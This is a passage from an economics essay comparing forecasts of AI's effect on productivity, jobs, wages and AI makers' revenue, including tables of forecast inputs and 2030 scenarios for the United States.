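The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put more generous numbers into Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got ten times his result, as the MIT Stone Center comparison shows.

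| Forecast | Exposed share | Profitable share | Saving per task | Adoption over time | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 27% | Not included | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 60% | 50% | 40% | Not included | 6.8% in ten years |
| Arnon, 2025 | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | Curve from older technologies | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Merali, 2025 | 20% | 100% | 175% (as extra output) | Not included | 20% in ten years |

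Several inputs together explain the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. Their exposed share is 3 times his, their profitable share 2.2 times and their saving 1.5 times. With a slightly higher labour share, these differences multiply to ten. Each choice is defensible on its own. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely estimate the inputs to such forecasts directly, especially how fast the gains shrink as AI moves on to harder tasks.

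A forecast depends as much on how tasks fit together as on its inputs. In its January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. Allowing for tasks that Claude fails cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Assuming also that slow tasks hold up the rest of a job, as in the O-ring models, cut it to between 0.6 and 0.8. If workers could instead shift their time to the tasks that AI speeds up most, the original 1.8 would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6. The estimate left out rarely seen tasks, and including them raises it to about 5 points a year, according to a footnote. All these figures come from records of the same two services in one week of November 2025.

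### If AI could do nearly everything

Each missing term lowers the job count to reflect an obstacle, such as a task the machine can't do or a firm that hasn't reorganised. Suppose AI could do nearly every task in a job and could also install itself, by connecting to the firm's records, rewriting the procedures, testing the result and checking its own output. Set-up would cost little even for a firm with five workers, so f would approach 1. Firms would no longer wait years for scarce staff to reorganise the work, so d would approach 1 much sooner. The simple count would then come close to a forecast of the work that machines take over.

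Extra demand would also stop protecting jobs, because machines would do the extra work too. If machines did 94 per cent of the work in the invented occupation at a tenth of the wage, it would lose 85 per cent of its jobs at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and 61 per cent at an elasticity of 1. An elasticity of 2 would still save the jobs in this calculation, but only if customers bought 42 times as much as before. If machines did all the work, no jobs would remain at any elasticity.

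For this to happen, several things would have to be true at once:

- AI would have to do the remaining tasks well, including those that depend on judgement, physical skill or a client's trust.
- Its mistakes would have to be rare enough, or cheap enough to insure, that nobody had to read everything it produced.
- Laws and customers would have to accept decisions that no person had made.
- There would have to be enough chips and electricity to do the work of millions of people for less than their wages.

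All of this is possible, and Merali found a hint of it. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7, while people using models averaged about 4.3 however good the model was. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. If that held for longer and messier work, employers would have a reason to remove people from the work entirely, and the usual argument that humans will keep the last few steps would fail.

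Acemoglu accepts the logic, and told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can). He doubts that AGI is near, because current models can't read social situations and do badly on complex work where mistakes are costly. Anthropic takes the possibility more seriously in a 2026 policy paper, which warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labour.

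Korinek, Jones and other economists at the company model three paths for the United States to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). They multiply the share of tasks AI affects by the share of cases in which firms use it, a term that combines f and d. The outcomes below are from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI affects | Cases where firms use it | Tasks AI does | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
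|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little changed |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

Even in the extreme scenario, AI does under a third of all tasks, though almost half of today's cognitive work. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Yet total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, as Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, but the economy is a third larger, so that 45 per cent equals about 60 per cent of what income would have been without AI. A job count would record the pay for every task AI does as a loss to workers. In this scenario, some workers lose a great deal, but others gain about as much.

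That balance may not survive further automation. Once machines can do the jobs that displaced workers would move into, nothing keeps wages from falling. Anthropic cites scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse.

The limiting case helps the sellers' forecast less, because revenue still depends on p. With s, f and d all at 1, the makers of AI for the invented occupation would collect the full $60 billion only if they could charge the whole wage. That could happen if one company had no serious rival, or if computing were so scarce that employers bid its price up to the cost of a person. With several competing sellers and plentiful chips, p might be 0.1 or lower. The makers would then collect $6 billion a year or less for AI that did every job in the occupation, at most a sixth of the $36 billion the count began with.
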